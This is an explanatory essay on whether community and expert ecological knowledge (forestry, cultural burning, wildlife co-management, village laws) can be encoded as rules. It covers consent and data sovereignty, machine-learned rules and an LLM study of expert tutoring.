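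Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Honey collectors in South India may learn the facts about bees and honey when they are young, but they can't collect any honey until they have grown and practised climbing trees. An engineer might use a description of the climb's forces and joint angles to build a climbing machine, but a child would learn very little from it. Whether such knowledge can be encoded therefore depends on who or what will use the record.

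Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins's example in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who bake and eat bread. Basket weavers of the Karuk and Yurok peoples in northern California make similar judgements about hazel. They want the straight shoots that grow after a fire. A rule could specify length, thickness and even a permitted bend, but it would record the weavers' standard only at the time it was written. If they began making a different basket, they would change the standard among themselves and the rule would be out of date.

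Collins believes that the first two can be made explicit in principle. He thinks nobody can foresee how to do this for the third, though someone may yet find a way. He stresses that all three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. A forester who says "you just have to see it" could be describing any of them, and an interviewer who stops there may miss knowledge that one more question would have recovered.

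### Testing knowledge and skill separately

If explicit knowledge and skill are different, a test of one may not predict the other. Kightley, Reyes-García and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill*, examined this with 15 men and 28 women in three villages of the Tsimane', who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. The men answered 16 true-or-false questions about which plants and feathers are suitable for bows and arrows. The women answered 32 about the colours that different plants dye thread. Each person's knowledge score depended on how closely their answers agreed with everyone else's.

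To measure skill, the researchers borrowed each man's best fishing arrow and each woman's best woven bag, and had the other participants in the village rank them. In pretests, nobody could identify who had made an item, so favouritism is unlikely.

Knowledge did not predict skill. Kightley and colleagues report regressions but do not report a simple correlation. In their main regression without interaction terms, which controlled for sex, village and the age of the item, the coefficient for knowledge was −0.28 (p = 0.23). Both scores range from 0 to 1, so someone who scored 0.5 higher on knowledge would be expected to score about 0.14 lower on skill, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

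This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The researchers calculated that they needed 87 people, and their test had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a relationship of the size they estimated. The men's knowledge scores were also nearly all high. More seriously, the women said they judged bags by the tightness and intricacy of the weave, but the questions were about dyes, so a weaver who could explain thread tension in full would get no credit for it. Earlier work with the Tsimane' had found a weak positive relationship between knowledge of plants and the skills people said they had. The result is a good reason not to use a plant quiz as a measure of skill, but it doesn't show that the weavers' skill cannot be described.

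Bruyere, Trimarco and Lemungesi (2016), in *A comparison of traditional plant knowledge between students and herders*, studied how young men in Samburu, northern Kenya, learn about plants. They compared 33 schoolboys with 26 *moran*, young men who herd livestock. Each walked a 100-metre path with ten marked points and named every plant he could within a metre of each point. Elders had chosen 15 of the species as culturally important, and anyone who recognised one of these was asked about its uses.

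| Average per person | Students | Herders |
|---|---|---|
| Plants named | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Important species named (out of 15) | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| Correct facts about important species | 10.3 | 17.9 |

How often participants herded was the only significant predictor of how many plants they named, and it accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation. Herders gave more facts than students mostly because they recognised more species, and participants could give facts only about species they had named. For each important species they recognised, students gave about 1.2 facts and herders about 1.4.

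The herders were volunteers from a livestock market, so they may not be typical, and the comparison can't prove that herding caused the difference. Plant names and uses are easy to write down, yet boys who didn't herd had learned far fewer of them. Even explicit knowledge can reach most people only through work, so a community that stops herding may lose it. The project later gave schools a guide containing the names and uses, which may help, but Bruyere and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

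### Plans that nobody made

A rule writer can also go wrong by recording a plan where there was none. In a 1989 essay, "Agriculture as a performance", the anthropologist Paul Richards drew on farming in West Africa to argue that the layout of a field of mixed crops is often the result of a season's events, though an outsider may take it for a design. The farmer sows one crop, loses part of it to drought, fills the gaps with whatever seed is left, and adjusts again when the rain returns. To explain the field, a researcher has to reconstruct that sequence.

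The farmer's knowledge can still be written as rules. "IF the seedlings have died AND there is still time for a quicker crop AND seed is available, THEN resow the gaps" is a reasonable one. But this rule describes a response, and a program that recommended the final layout instead would be advising farmers to copy the effects of someone else's drought. Thinning is partly a performance too. If a falling tree breaks the top of one the forester meant to keep, she may spare its neighbour instead. A list of felled trees, such as the one Daume and Robertson used to score their rules, doesn't show which choices she planned and which she improvised.

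Interviews can produce the same illusion. In 1983, Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described knowledge acquisition as mining jewels of knowledge out of experts' heads. Bradshaw and Boose (1992), in *Mediating Representations for Knowledge Acquisition*, reject the comparison, drawing on work by Bradshaw with Kenneth Ford and Jack Adams-Webber. In their view, the expert and the interviewer build a model together, and its formal statements are new rather than restatements of a coherent body of knowledge already in the expert's mind. The resulting rules may be useful even if they are not what guided the expert's work.

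The tapkan network supports them, because researchers assembled it from many farmers' statements. *Foundations of a Structured Approach to Characterising Domain Knowledge*, by Paton, Nwana and colleagues, also supports them, because it found that specialists in neural networks could give no theoretical reason for how many units a network should have. If an interviewer had pressed these specialists for a reason, they might well have invented one on the spot.

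Bradshaw and Boose judge a model by how far it helps people understand the subject, and they regard every model as an oversimplification. That standard is sensible for a program that gives advice, but less satisfactory when an agency presents the rules as "what the elders know", since a useful model may still misrepresent the elders' knowledge. Comparing interviews to mining is also sometimes fair, because some facts, such as a plant's name or the year of the last fire, were already known to someone before the interviewer asked.

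### Deciding to light a cultural burn

In cultural burning, Indigenous peoples use fire to look after land, for instance to encourage food plants or keep woodland open. Government agencies also burn on purpose, usually under a written plan with a prescription, the range of conditions in which the crew may light the fire. An invented prescription for grassy woodland is: IF the temperature is 15–25 °C AND relative humidity is 35–55 per cent AND the wind is 5–12 km/h AND the moisture of the dead grass is 9–14 per cent, THEN the burn may go ahead.

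The crew can measure all four. For the last, someone weighs a sample of grass, dries it in an oven and weighs it again. If 100 g dries to 90 g, the moisture is 10/90, or about 11 per cent. There are upper and lower limits because fire may escape in drier grass or stronger wind, and goes out in damp grass. But burn plans for US federal land also require a small test fire, and someone has to watch it and decide whether to continue.

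Victor Steffensen, a descendant of the Tagalaka people of northern Queensland, learned burning on Cape York from two Kuku Thaypan elders, George Musgrave and Tommy George. In *Fire Country* (2020), Steffensen writes that the burner first identifies the type of country from its soil, trees and grasses, because each type is ready to burn at a different time. If the grass has dried in one type while the next is still green, the fire stops at the boundary by itself. He wants a slow, cool fire that lets animals escape and leaves the canopy unscorched.

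The invented prescription would miss the boundary. A sample from a dry ridge might give 11 per cent while the grass in the gully below was far too wet to burn, or the gully might have dried as well, leaving nothing to stop the fire. This is a fault in that rule and not in rules generally, since a crew could sample each type of country separately and add the condition "AND the neighbouring grass is still green". Much of what Steffensen reads could be recorded in this way:

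| Cue | How someone could measure it | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dryness of the grass | Weighing and drying samples | A hand can test many more spots in a few minutes |
| How much grass is still green | Photographs or satellite images | Small patches under trees |
| Type of country | A map of soils and vegetation | Boundaries finer than the map |
| Speed and height of the flames | Video of the fire | What to do next |

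Field teaching matters most for the last row. Once the fire is moving, the burner has to decide where to light next, when to wait and when to put part of it out, and each action changes the fire she is responding to. This is performance in Richards's sense. A manual can list common situations, but a learner needs to see and feel real fires beside someone who can correct her before a mistake becomes dangerous. Some of what she learns may be relational knowledge that her teacher never thought to mention, so recording the teacher's corrections during burns would probably yield more rules than an interview at a desk.

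Published accounts alone cannot establish how much would then remain, but a trial could help. Several practitioners would visit the same sites separately, on different days, and decide whether to burn or wait while a crew recorded the measurable cues. If the measurements predicted nearly all their decisions, a prescription could reproduce the choice of day. If the practitioners agreed with one another on days when the measurements did not predict whether they would burn or wait, they would be responding to something the crew had not measured.

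Other questions would stay open. Practitioners in many places judge the right season by flowering plants or animal behaviour, but a warmer climate may shift those signs and the drying of the grass by different amounts. Researchers also disagree about how much cool burning protects a forest from wildfire in extreme weather, and how well methods learned in Cape York's savannas suit the denser forests of south-eastern Australia. Measurements and trials could help answer these questions, but they cannot determine who has the right to light the fire, which for many practitioners comes before reading the grass.

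## What happens to meaning, obligation and ownership when community knowledge is encoded?

People who know how to use a forest often have duties towards it and need permission to act, as with cultural burning. A rule writer can easily record the knowledge and omit the duties and permission, because the program will run without them.

### The sheep of the Ruby Range

*Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (Nadasdy, 2003) describes a case from the Yukon, in northern Canada, that concerns wild sheep but raises the same problem. Paul Nadasdy, an anthropologist, had argued in 1999 that officials who gather traditional knowledge compartmentalise it by sorting it into their agencies' own categories, such as wildlife or forestry. He argued that they also distil it by keeping only what fits the agencies' forms, usually numbers and lines on maps.

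A story told by Kluane people shows what can be lost. A man risked fines and prison to get a sheep for his father's funeral feast because he felt a proper ceremony required sheep meat. A wildlife agency would file this under sheep, separately from ceremony and law, and record the place, the date and the number of animals killed. The record would omit the son's obligation, which was the reason for the hunt.

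In 1995 the Kluane First Nation called a meeting about the falling number of Dall sheep in the Ruby Range. The meeting led to a committee of First Nations, government officials, environmental groups and outfitters, who run trips for trophy hunters. Kluane elders and hunters said that the sheep had been declining since the 1960s. They mainly blamed hunting, especially by outfitters, and wanted a ban or at least a quota. The biologists and outfitters saw a minor, temporary decline due to several years of bad weather. Some elders found that explanation disrespectful because it implied that the sheep were too stupid to look after themselves in their own homeland.

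Much of what the elders knew could be put on a form, although their respect for the sheep would be hard to record that way. Some remembered the range in the 1920s, whereas biologists had first surveyed it from the air in 1974. Over nearly three years, the committee put everyone's knowledge into text, numbers and maps. It then had to agree on how many sheep a healthy population should have. Every hunter who gave evidence said that the decline had begun before 1974, but the committee chose 1,314, the highest aerial count on record, from 1980. The biologists could not check the hunters' accounts independently. Nadasdy argues that the biologists could not have defended a higher target against the outfitters, who had considerable influence in the Yukon government.

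The biologists did accept figures from an outfitter. Their survey in July 1996 found 147 fewer sheep than the year before, a fall of almost 26 per cent. That autumn, the outfitter's eight guides counted about 100 more sheep in one part of the range than the survey had. He and the biologists met and concluded that these sheep had been outside the survey area in July. Kluane members were not at the meeting, and they pointed out that the outfitter had a financial reason to report more sheep. His count was easier to use than the elders' memories because it was recent and followed the same map divisions as the survey. But combining it with the survey still took some guesswork about where the sheep had been, and the biologists never trusted the elders' memories in the same way.

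The elders were not necessarily right about the cause, but a biologist who doubted their explanation could still have shared their alarm. Biologists told the committee that sheep in Alaska had declined by 40 to 70 per cent, even in areas with little or no hunting. This is evidence against hunting as the main cause, but also against treating the decline as minor. The 1996 figures imply that there were roughly 570 sheep in 1995, less than half the 1980 count if both surveys covered the same area.

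The committee made 24 recommendations. The main one on hunting was a voluntary quota of 2 per cent of the sheep population, all of it allocated to the outfitters. Other licensed hunters were to stop hunting sheep, and Kluane hunters, who said they had already stopped, were not to start again. In 1997 one outfitter killed 17 sheep after promising to stop at 12. By spring 1998 the government had acted on only one recommendation, a restriction on all-terrain vehicles that it had been considering anyway. Most of the biologists still thought the process was a success because hostile groups had talked civilly and reached agreement, but most of the Kluane members thought it had failed because nothing had changed for the sheep.

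The committee had already translated the hunters' knowledge into a form biologists could use, so a better formal language would not have helped. Nadasdy thinks the translation may even have weakened the Kluane position. With the elders' knowledge on file, biologists could say they had incorporated it even if they invited no elders.

Nadasdy argues in *The Anti-politics of TEK* that joint management of this kind turns the question of who should govern wildlife into a technical question about how to collect and combine knowledge. He draws on the anthropologist James Ferguson's work on development in Lesotho. When a development worker asked what his country could do for the people there, Ferguson suggested sanctions against apartheid South Africa, and the man replied irritably that he had meant development. Nadasdy suggests giving First Nations full power to decide about wildlife. His case does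 not show that the sheep would do better under that arrangement, and he does not claim that all joint management fails.

Other work from northern Canada is more hopeful. Manseau, Parlee and Ayles think traditional knowledge can change the assumptions and goals of state management, though they add that local decision-making power is often critical. Polfus (2022) describes caribou research that grew out of questions raised with five Sahtú Dene and Métis communities. Researchers worked with elders and local resource councils, and studied both caribou genetics and Dene ways of classifying caribou. In the Ruby Range, by contrast, the committee limited its discussion to the biologists' survey area, which excluded the White River country to the north, where one hunter remembered counting 600 sheep from a single mountain in 1953.

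### Who benefits from a database?

The political scientist Arun Agrawal, in *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge*, rejects the sharp contrast between the two kinds of knowledge and calls for greater autonomy for Indigenous peoples. In a 2002 essay, he describes how database makers process the knowledge they collect. They separate the useful element from everything around it, test it by scientific standards, and then state it in general terms so that people elsewhere can apply it.

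Suppose a healer treats wounds with a certain bark, which she gathers in one season, after a prayer, for patients she knows. The database maker records only that the bark treats wounds. A laboratory then finds an active compound, and the entry becomes "extract of this bark helps wounds heal". The season may have affected the bark's strength, but nobody tested that. The entry is now ordinary science, and its users no longer need the healer.

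Agrawal doubts that such storage helps people like her. A drug company can do far more with the entry than her village can, and the entry does nothing to secure the forest where she gathers the bark. He would rather communities gained enough control over their land and lives to keep using and changing what they know.

India's government databases of traditional medicine have attracted similar criticism. *Database as an Experiment* reports the objection that they break the complex compositions of Ayurveda, a long-established Indian system of medicine, into single botanical units that suit the global drug industry. But the databases also help to stop companies from monopolising known remedies. In 1997 the US patent office cancelled a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, after Indian scientists produced older texts describing the same use. India then built a digital library where patent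 examiners can find such texts, although it gives healers neither income nor control.

AKT, the toolkit used to record Nepali farmers' knowledge of trees, avoids part of Agrawal's criticism because it stores farmers' statements whether or not a scientist has tested them. But it still separates those statements from the conversations they came from, and its developers looked for knowledge that applied across a region.

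### The case for separating knowledge from the knower

Sinclair and Joshi, who helped to develop and apply this method, answer critics who object that researchers should involve local people rather than extract their knowledge. These critics argue that farmers who take part in a project bring their knowledge with them, so nobody needs to write it down.

They call the choice between involving people and recording what they know a false one, since a project can do both. They define knowledge as understanding that a person can articulate, so by definition it can be separated from the person who holds it. They see no reason to take farmers' knowledge less seriously than scientists' knowledge, which nobody objects to using without the scientists present.

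Sinclair and Joshi also defend incomplete records. The anthropologist Roy Ellen had argued that outsiders must understand a practice's whole cultural setting before they can use the knowledge in it effectively. Sinclair and Joshi prefer Andrew Vayda's approach, in which a researcher starts from one action and works outwards only as far as needed to explain it. Under this approach, a record of how trees affect crops can be useful without an account of marriage or religion.

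Two examples support their view that spiritual and practical explanations can be separated. In Zambia, people may say that venom killed a snakebite victim, and that witchcraft is why the snake bit that person rather than someone else. In Mayan belief, people were made of maize, so selling maize was like selling people. This belief kept farmers from growing maize commercially, but they still knew a great deal about how it grows. The general point is that spiritual beliefs more often limit what people do than what they know.

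They argue that written records can give communities more influence over researchers and officials, who otherwise waste effort telling farmers what they already know. Records also reveal gaps in farmers' knowledge. Nepali farmers could explain in detail how leaves affect falling rain but knew much less about roots, which they can't see. In Honduras, farmers did not know about the tiny wasps and flies whose larvae kill crop pests, but they began to encourage these insects after being taught about them. Scientists learn from the records too. Farmers' knowledge of how much fodder varies within a single tree species led researchers to change how they sampled leaves. The software's source tags also let contributors receive credit and a share of any value their statements produce.

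This is a good answer to the claim that recording knowledge is always extractive, and to the demand that researchers record everything or nothing. It works best for explanations, because an explanation such as "large leaves make large drops" is useful to a farmer of any religion.

Recording ecological facts without the beliefs that accompany them works much less well when a program uses the record to recommend or make decisions. If beliefs limit what people do, the program needs to include those beliefs. With accurate facts about soil and prices, it might still advise a Mayan farmer to grow maize for sale, which the farmer would consider immoral.

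The reply also assumes that people in power will listen once they have a clear record. The Ruby Range committee had such a record, but the hunters gained almost nothing. Putting a person's name beside a statement also doesn't give them any say in how others use it. The names can disappear too, as the Nepali farmers' names did when Walker merged two knowledge bases.

Deciding whose statements represent a community is also a problem. Singleton, Gillette and colleagues (2021), in *Toward productive complicity*, reviewed 112 environmental science publications from 2020 that used traditional knowledge, and found that the publications tended to treat it as the uniform property of a whole people and to pay too little attention to power. Treating all Sámi as reindeer herders, for instance, has made it harder for other Sámi to win rights that suit their needs. The review doesn't count how often each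 fault occurs. It recommends asking whom the knowledge is for, who benefits, how people share the credit, and what the work gives back.

Communities sometimes want a simplified public version of their culture. In *Archives and Cultural Legibility*, Coombe and Kisin (2021) argue against automatically equating such records with alienation, because peoples also make their culture readable to outsiders when they seek political standing. A community may therefore have good reasons for choosing a written rule, even if it distorts what the community knows.

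### Rules that communities wrote themselves

The Székely, a Hungarian-speaking people in Transylvania, now part of Romania, wrote village rules of their own accord. *Landscape ethnoecological knowledge base and management of ecosystem services* (Molnár, Gellény and colleagues, 2015) analyses 72 laws from 52 of their villages, written between 1581 and 1847. These laws contain 898 regulations on the use of land, water, plants and animals, and many already resemble IF-THEN rules. In one village, nobody could keep cattle in the hay meadows after 24 April. In another, herdsmen could gather fallen dead wood in protected forests, except oak.

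The laws leave out much that villagers already knew. They name only 12 kinds of wild plant, whereas people in the region today know 150 to 250. They hardly ever describe the state of the forest, presumably because villagers could see it. Villagers could follow the laws because they had this background knowledge, but a program or an outsider would need it spelled out.

Molnár and colleagues conclude that the laws helped villages to manage their land sustainably for at least 300 years. Laws are better evidence of what people intended than of what happened in the forest, and some of these laws include complaints that villagers had nearly destroyed the beech woods. Nobles, free peasants and serfs had unequal rights, and some places allowed only nobles to fish. A community's own rule may therefore serve some of its members at the expense of others.

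*Traditional ecological knowledge on the slope of Mount Lawu, Indonesia* (Sumarwati, 2022) describes unwritten rules that farmers in Central Java followed. In the past, anyone who wanted to fell a tree first needed approval from the local environmental coordinators and the village elders. People also held a ritual to ask the forest's guardian spirits for permission, and they planted replacement trees. The regular village cleaning ceremony included a procession to plant trees. Residents also give practical reasons for protecting the forest, since felling on the steep slopes causes landslides and dries up springs.

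### Encoding a permission to fell

Under one Székely law, a villager who wanted to build had to ask the village court for permission to fell trees. The court gave him a slip stating the number of trees, their species and their location. A developer could encode this as follows:

```
IF the applicant belongs to the village
AND the timber is for building
AND the court has issued a slip
AND the tree matches the species and location on the slip
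AND the number already felled is below the number on the slip
THEN the applicant may fell the tree
```

If the slip allows four oaks on the north slope and the applicant has felled three, the program would allow one more oak there and refuse a beech or a fifth oak. A forest guard could use the program, and it would probably catch more cheating than a worn paper slip.

The permission has become a yes-or-no entry. The program can check that the court issued a slip but not whether it should have. The court could consider whether the man needed a barn or had sold the timber from his last request. If the developer wants the program to issue slips too, she has to replace the court's judgement with conditions, such as "the household has had no building timber for ten years". This might reduce favouritism, a benefit in a village with nobles and serfs. But the developer would then be deciding who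 gets timber, since she chose the ten-year condition.

Exceptions are harder to encode. Another village banned lime-burning in the community forest but allowed it "under certain circumstances" with the community's permission, and the law did not list the circumstances. A developer could omit the exception, which would make the rule stricter than the villagers intended. She could list the exceptions they had made before, but the program would reject a reasonable new request. Or the program could send every such request to the village meeting, which would keep the exception, but the decision would no longer be automated.

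The entry for the slip also has to record who granted it. Székely villages elected their leaders, and their laws often stressed that a judge could decide only "with the support of the community". The program might accept a slip that the neighbours reject because the judge has lost that support. Storing the judge's name and office would help, as would letting villagers contest a slip, but the program can't determine whether the judge has the community's support.

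Villagers were also obliged to help with enforcement, each taking a turn guarding the crops, hay and trees. Guards who failed to produce an offender had to pay for the damage, but they received part of the fine if they succeeded. Cameras could replace the guards and spare people some cold nights, but the village would lose a shared duty and perhaps a way for younger people to get to know the forest.

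On Mount Lawu, the developer would also need an entry for the ritual. "Ritual held: yes" records that people asked the spirits, but using it as proof of permission would equate asking with receiving permission. Sumarwati does not report how people recognised a refusal. If the spirits could refuse, the program needs a field for their answer, and only someone the villagers trust to interpret that answer could fill it in.

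Leaving out the ritual because it has no ecological effect could also change how the rule develops over time. The same villagers ban planting rice and say that breaking the ban brings disaster. The ban also makes agricultural sense because the slopes are cold, wet and steep. If a rule writer recorded only the agricultural reason, the rule would lapse once a breeder produced rice that grew well there, but the ban would still apply for villagers who keep it out of respect for their ancestors.

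### Consent and control

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) states that Indigenous peoples have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their traditional knowledge. The declaration is not a treaty, so its legal force depends largely on national law. Indigenous organisations have produced more specific principles for running a database, which the declaration doesn't explain.

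In 1998, First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles: ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal information. It controls how others collect and use that information, and it can see the information no matter who holds it. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other rights easier to enforce. A community whose rules are stored only on a ministry's server may own them in principle but be unable to stop the ministry from using them.

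In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). It was responding to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but says little about whether the people the data describes will benefit. The principles are based on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.

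None of these documents was written for rule bases, but they have fairly clear consequences for anyone building one:

| Matter | What the community should be able to do | What the rule base needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | See all its own rules and decide who else may see them | Separate permissions for each rule, and a copy the community holds |
| Withdrawal | End its consent and have a rule removed | Links from each rule to its sources and to everything derived from it |
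| Credit | Decide whom to name, and share in any benefit | Source tags that survive copying and merging |
| Revision | Approve or reject changes | A history of versions, and a named body that signs off each change |

When someone withdraws a statement, the program may also have to remove conclusions it drew from that statement. Suppose three farmers have said that a certain tree has large leaves, and the program has combined this with other statements to predict erosion. If one farmer withdraws, the other two still support the statement. If all three withdraw, the program should remove both the statement and the prediction, unless other evidence supports the prediction. It can do this only if it has recorded each step that led to the prediction. Nobody can recall copies that have already left the system, and people need to know this before they agree to an interview.

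Individual and collective consent can also conflict. A farmer may be happy to share a remedy that her community considers its own, or a council may agree to share something that an elder received in confidence. SwedBio points out that intellectual and cultural rights often affect how, when and under what conditions people can share knowledge. A rule builder therefore has to find out who can give consent for each kind of knowledge, because one signature from a band office may not be enough.

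Restricting access also conflicts with the transparency that makes rules attractive. If a program's instruction to avoid a grove includes the reason, that it contains a burial site, the harvester operator learns where the site is. The program could instead display "do not enter; contact the community office". The operator then cannot check the reason, but someone with the authority to explain it can decide how much to disclose.

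Some existing systems give communities or their members control over the knowledge they record. Mukurtu, an archive platform that began with the Warumungu community in central Australia, lets a community decide who may view each item according to its own customs, for example by family or gender. SIKU, an app developed by an Inuit-led charity in Nunavut, lets hunters record ice conditions and wildlife in their own language while keeping ownership of their posts. Both store observations, stories and images, not rules for making decisions. They show that detailed community control is technically feasible, but not that it improves the management of land or wildlife.

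International policy has moved in the same direction. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2024 to create a permanent body on traditional knowledge, which first met in Panama in October 2025. Also in 2025, the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. Developers can use it for source tags, as a common way to record where knowledge came from.

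Maliao and Tóthmérész (2025), in *Braiding traditional ecological knowledge and Western science*, prefer "braiding" to "integration", which can imply that one body of knowledge absorbs the other. They want researchers to treat knowledge holders as partners, not just informants. Their paper is a plan for a review of freshwater management that will record which ethical protocols researchers report and in which direction knowledge flows. A new word will not change much by itself. The Ruby Range committee also described its members as partners, though without using the word, and the biologists still kept control of the target.

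### Who may change a rule?

Székely villagers revised their laws as conditions changed. One text explains that laws must change "to fit the spirit of the times" because human thoughts change. The authority to revise a law came from the community that had made it.

When a forester adds "AND the ground is not frozen" to a rule about heavy machines, she corrects a technical mistake. If she adds "unless timber prices are high" to a community's rule about a protected grove, she overrides a decision that wasn't hers to make, but the software treats both changes as extra conditions.

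One workable arrangement would let any user suspend a rule that seems to be causing harm but let only the community amend it. A manager who saw a burn killing mature trees could stop further burns at once, and the community would then decide what to do about the rule. Suspensions need a time limit, or a manager could abolish an unwelcome rule by never lifting its suspension. Users should also be able to suspend a rule only when doing so prevents a change to the forest, such as a burn. If they could suspend a rule that protects a grove, someone could fell it the same afternoon.

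Outsiders also cannot easily tell which parts of a practice can change. On Mount Lawu, villagers must make their ceremonial offerings from maize, not rice. They used to pound the maize by hand in a mortar but now take it to a mill, which saves effort and gives a smoother flour. Someone who had encoded the full procedure thirty years ago could not have known from the text that the mortar, unlike the maize, was optional.

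## Can machine learning recover rules that experts cannot state?

Machine learning offers a way around the problem of experts who can't state their rules. Researchers record which trees foresters choose, and an algorithm searches for rules that would produce the same choices. Similarly, someone who had watched the ceremonies on Mount Lawu for thirty years could have worked out without asking that the mortar was optional, because they would have seen people give it up but keep the maize.

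Marteloscopes are a good source of such records because researchers have measured every tree in them. Hedberg analysed the Czech marking exercise with logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of selection changes with each feature of a tree. The trainer strongly preferred large, dominant habitat trees surrounded by other species, while several student groups responded less to these features. Nobody had to put a preference into words, but the method can find preferences only for measured features.

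Harvesters could supply far more data. According to Tarvainen, Riekki and colleagues, modern machines precisely record the size and position of the trees they cut. But an algorithm also needs data on the trees the operator left standing. Tarvainen and colleagues used data from seven Finnish stands to develop a way of estimating what remained. Their method gives only totals for the stand, which are not enough to learn why an operator cut one tree rather than its neighbour.

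### One set of choices, two rules

In this invented example, a forester has considered eight neighbours of elite trees and felled three.

| Tree | Species | Crown overlap with elite tree | Distance from elite tree | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oak | 50% | 2.0 m | Spared |
| 2 | Beech | 45% | 2.5 m | Felled |
| 3 | Beech | 40% | 3.0 m | Felled |
| 4 | Beech | 30% | 3.5 m | Felled |
| 5 | Beech | 20% | 4.5 m | Spared |
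| 6 | Beech | 10% | 5.5 m | Spared |
| 7 | Oak | 10% | 6.0 m | Spared |
| 8 | Beech | 5% | 6.5 m | Spared |

A decision-tree algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the felled trees from the spared ones. Without any question, the best guess is that she spares every tree, which is wrong three times. Asking whether the tree is a beech doesn't help, because she felled three beeches and spared three. Asking whether the overlap exceeds 25 per cent leaves only one mistake, tree 1. The algorithm then takes the four trees with a large overlap and asks which are beeches, which removes that mistake too. The result is rule A, but a question about distance would have worked equally well and given rule B:

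- Rule A: IF the crown overlap is more than 25 per cent AND the tree is a beech, THEN fell it.
- Rule B: IF the tree is less than 4 m away AND it is a beech, THEN fell it.

Both rules match all eight choices, because the closest trees here also have the largest overlap. They give different results for a beech 3 m away with a narrow crown and only 10 per cent overlap, which would be spared under rule A and felled under rule B. The condition about beech is even less certain, since it depends on a single spared oak.

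*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that very different models perform about equally well on a wide variety of datasets, which Breiman, a statistician, called the Rashomon effect. It also reports that very simple models often match complicated ones when the outcomes are noisy. Researchers can now list sets of decision trees that perform almost equally well. A rule writer could show a forester several of these trees and ask which ones are wrong, which is probably easier for the forester than stating a rule from scratch.

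The choice between such rules matters most when the forest changes. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compared decision programs that behaved identically but relied on different features, and found that they diverged when conditions shifted. A drought could make Rules A and B diverge in the same way, because it would thin the crowns without changing the distances.

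Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a similar example with pictures. A network that tells cats from dogs might fit a rule about ears or one about pupils, and a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits better. Budding adds that even the better rule only describes behaviour, and that it counts as tacit knowledge only if it corresponds to something inside the system that causes the behaviour. Researchers can look for this in a neural network by altering its parts. They can't do that to a forester, so a rule inferred from her choices describes at best what she responds to.

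CCFG's *How much agreement is there in tree marking?* (2018) points out that agreement in tree marking is much lower than in comparable medical experiments. An algorithm trained on several foresters' pooled records may therefore produce a compromise threshold that no forester uses.

Some thinning programs use machine learning but don't train it on foresters' felling choices. In *Selection of Trees for Thinning Using Machine Learning Algorithms and Competition Indices*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify each Korean pine by its crown's position relative to neighbouring crowns, with 71.6 per cent accuracy. They then used a competition index to select trees for felling, and judged the result by how evenly it spaced the remaining trees. This method may produce a good thinning, but it can't show how foresters choose which trees to fell.

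### Can a language model explain experts better than they can?

If experts' choices are recorded in words, a language model can read them and describe the pattern it finds. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutors replying to a child who had just made a mistake. They used 700 conversations collected by another team, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

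That team had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a list of options, such as "provide a hint". Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. The model produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement.

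They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored instructions or failed an attention check. Each person received one kind of guidance or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts' score for the same mistakes.

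| Guidance | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o inferred from conversations | 0.46 |
| Eight steps GPT-4o inferred from conversations | −0.09 |

Novices given the eight inferred steps scored about half a point higher than those given the experts' own steps, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Cho and colleagues conclude that the model uncovered tacit knowledge.

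The evidence better supports the view that the model wrote a more helpful set of instructions. Nearly all the improvement was in caring (0.82 points), while the difference in usefulness was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant. Around 60 per cent of the replies from this group opened with a phrase such as "Good try". The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit its steps into the experts' three-step format, so the layout of the instructions may explain much of it. A novice can easily follow an instruction to begin with praise, but if she is given a menu of ten strategies, she still has to decide which one to use, which is hard.

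Experts can also state advice such as encouraging students. In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college's tutor-training page scored as well overall as the inferred steps. But the inferred steps scored 0.4 points higher on usefulness, which is the best evidence that the model had learned something specific to teaching maths.

Cho and colleagues also found that the replies improved as the model was given more conversations, then levelled off. They take this as a sign that it learned how experts decide and did not just copy their style, but an expert's style also becomes clearer with more examples. Replies written with the eight steps scored 0.68 points above the experts' own, so the scores measure quality by the study's criteria, not resemblance to the experts. Showing that the model had recovered the experts' knowledge would require testing whether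 the steps predict what experts do in new cases, especially when the experts depart from standard advice. Nobody tested that, or whether the children learned more.

A better set of instructions is still valuable, and the method may suit forest work that happens in conversation, such as an older forester correcting a trainee's marking. It is less promising for a bare list of felled trees, because stand data omit much of what a forester sees, while a tutoring transcript contains most of what the tutor responded to. Cho and colleagues caution that they studied only one kind of expertise, a fairly observable one, over a short period.

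### Turning stated rules into checkable programs

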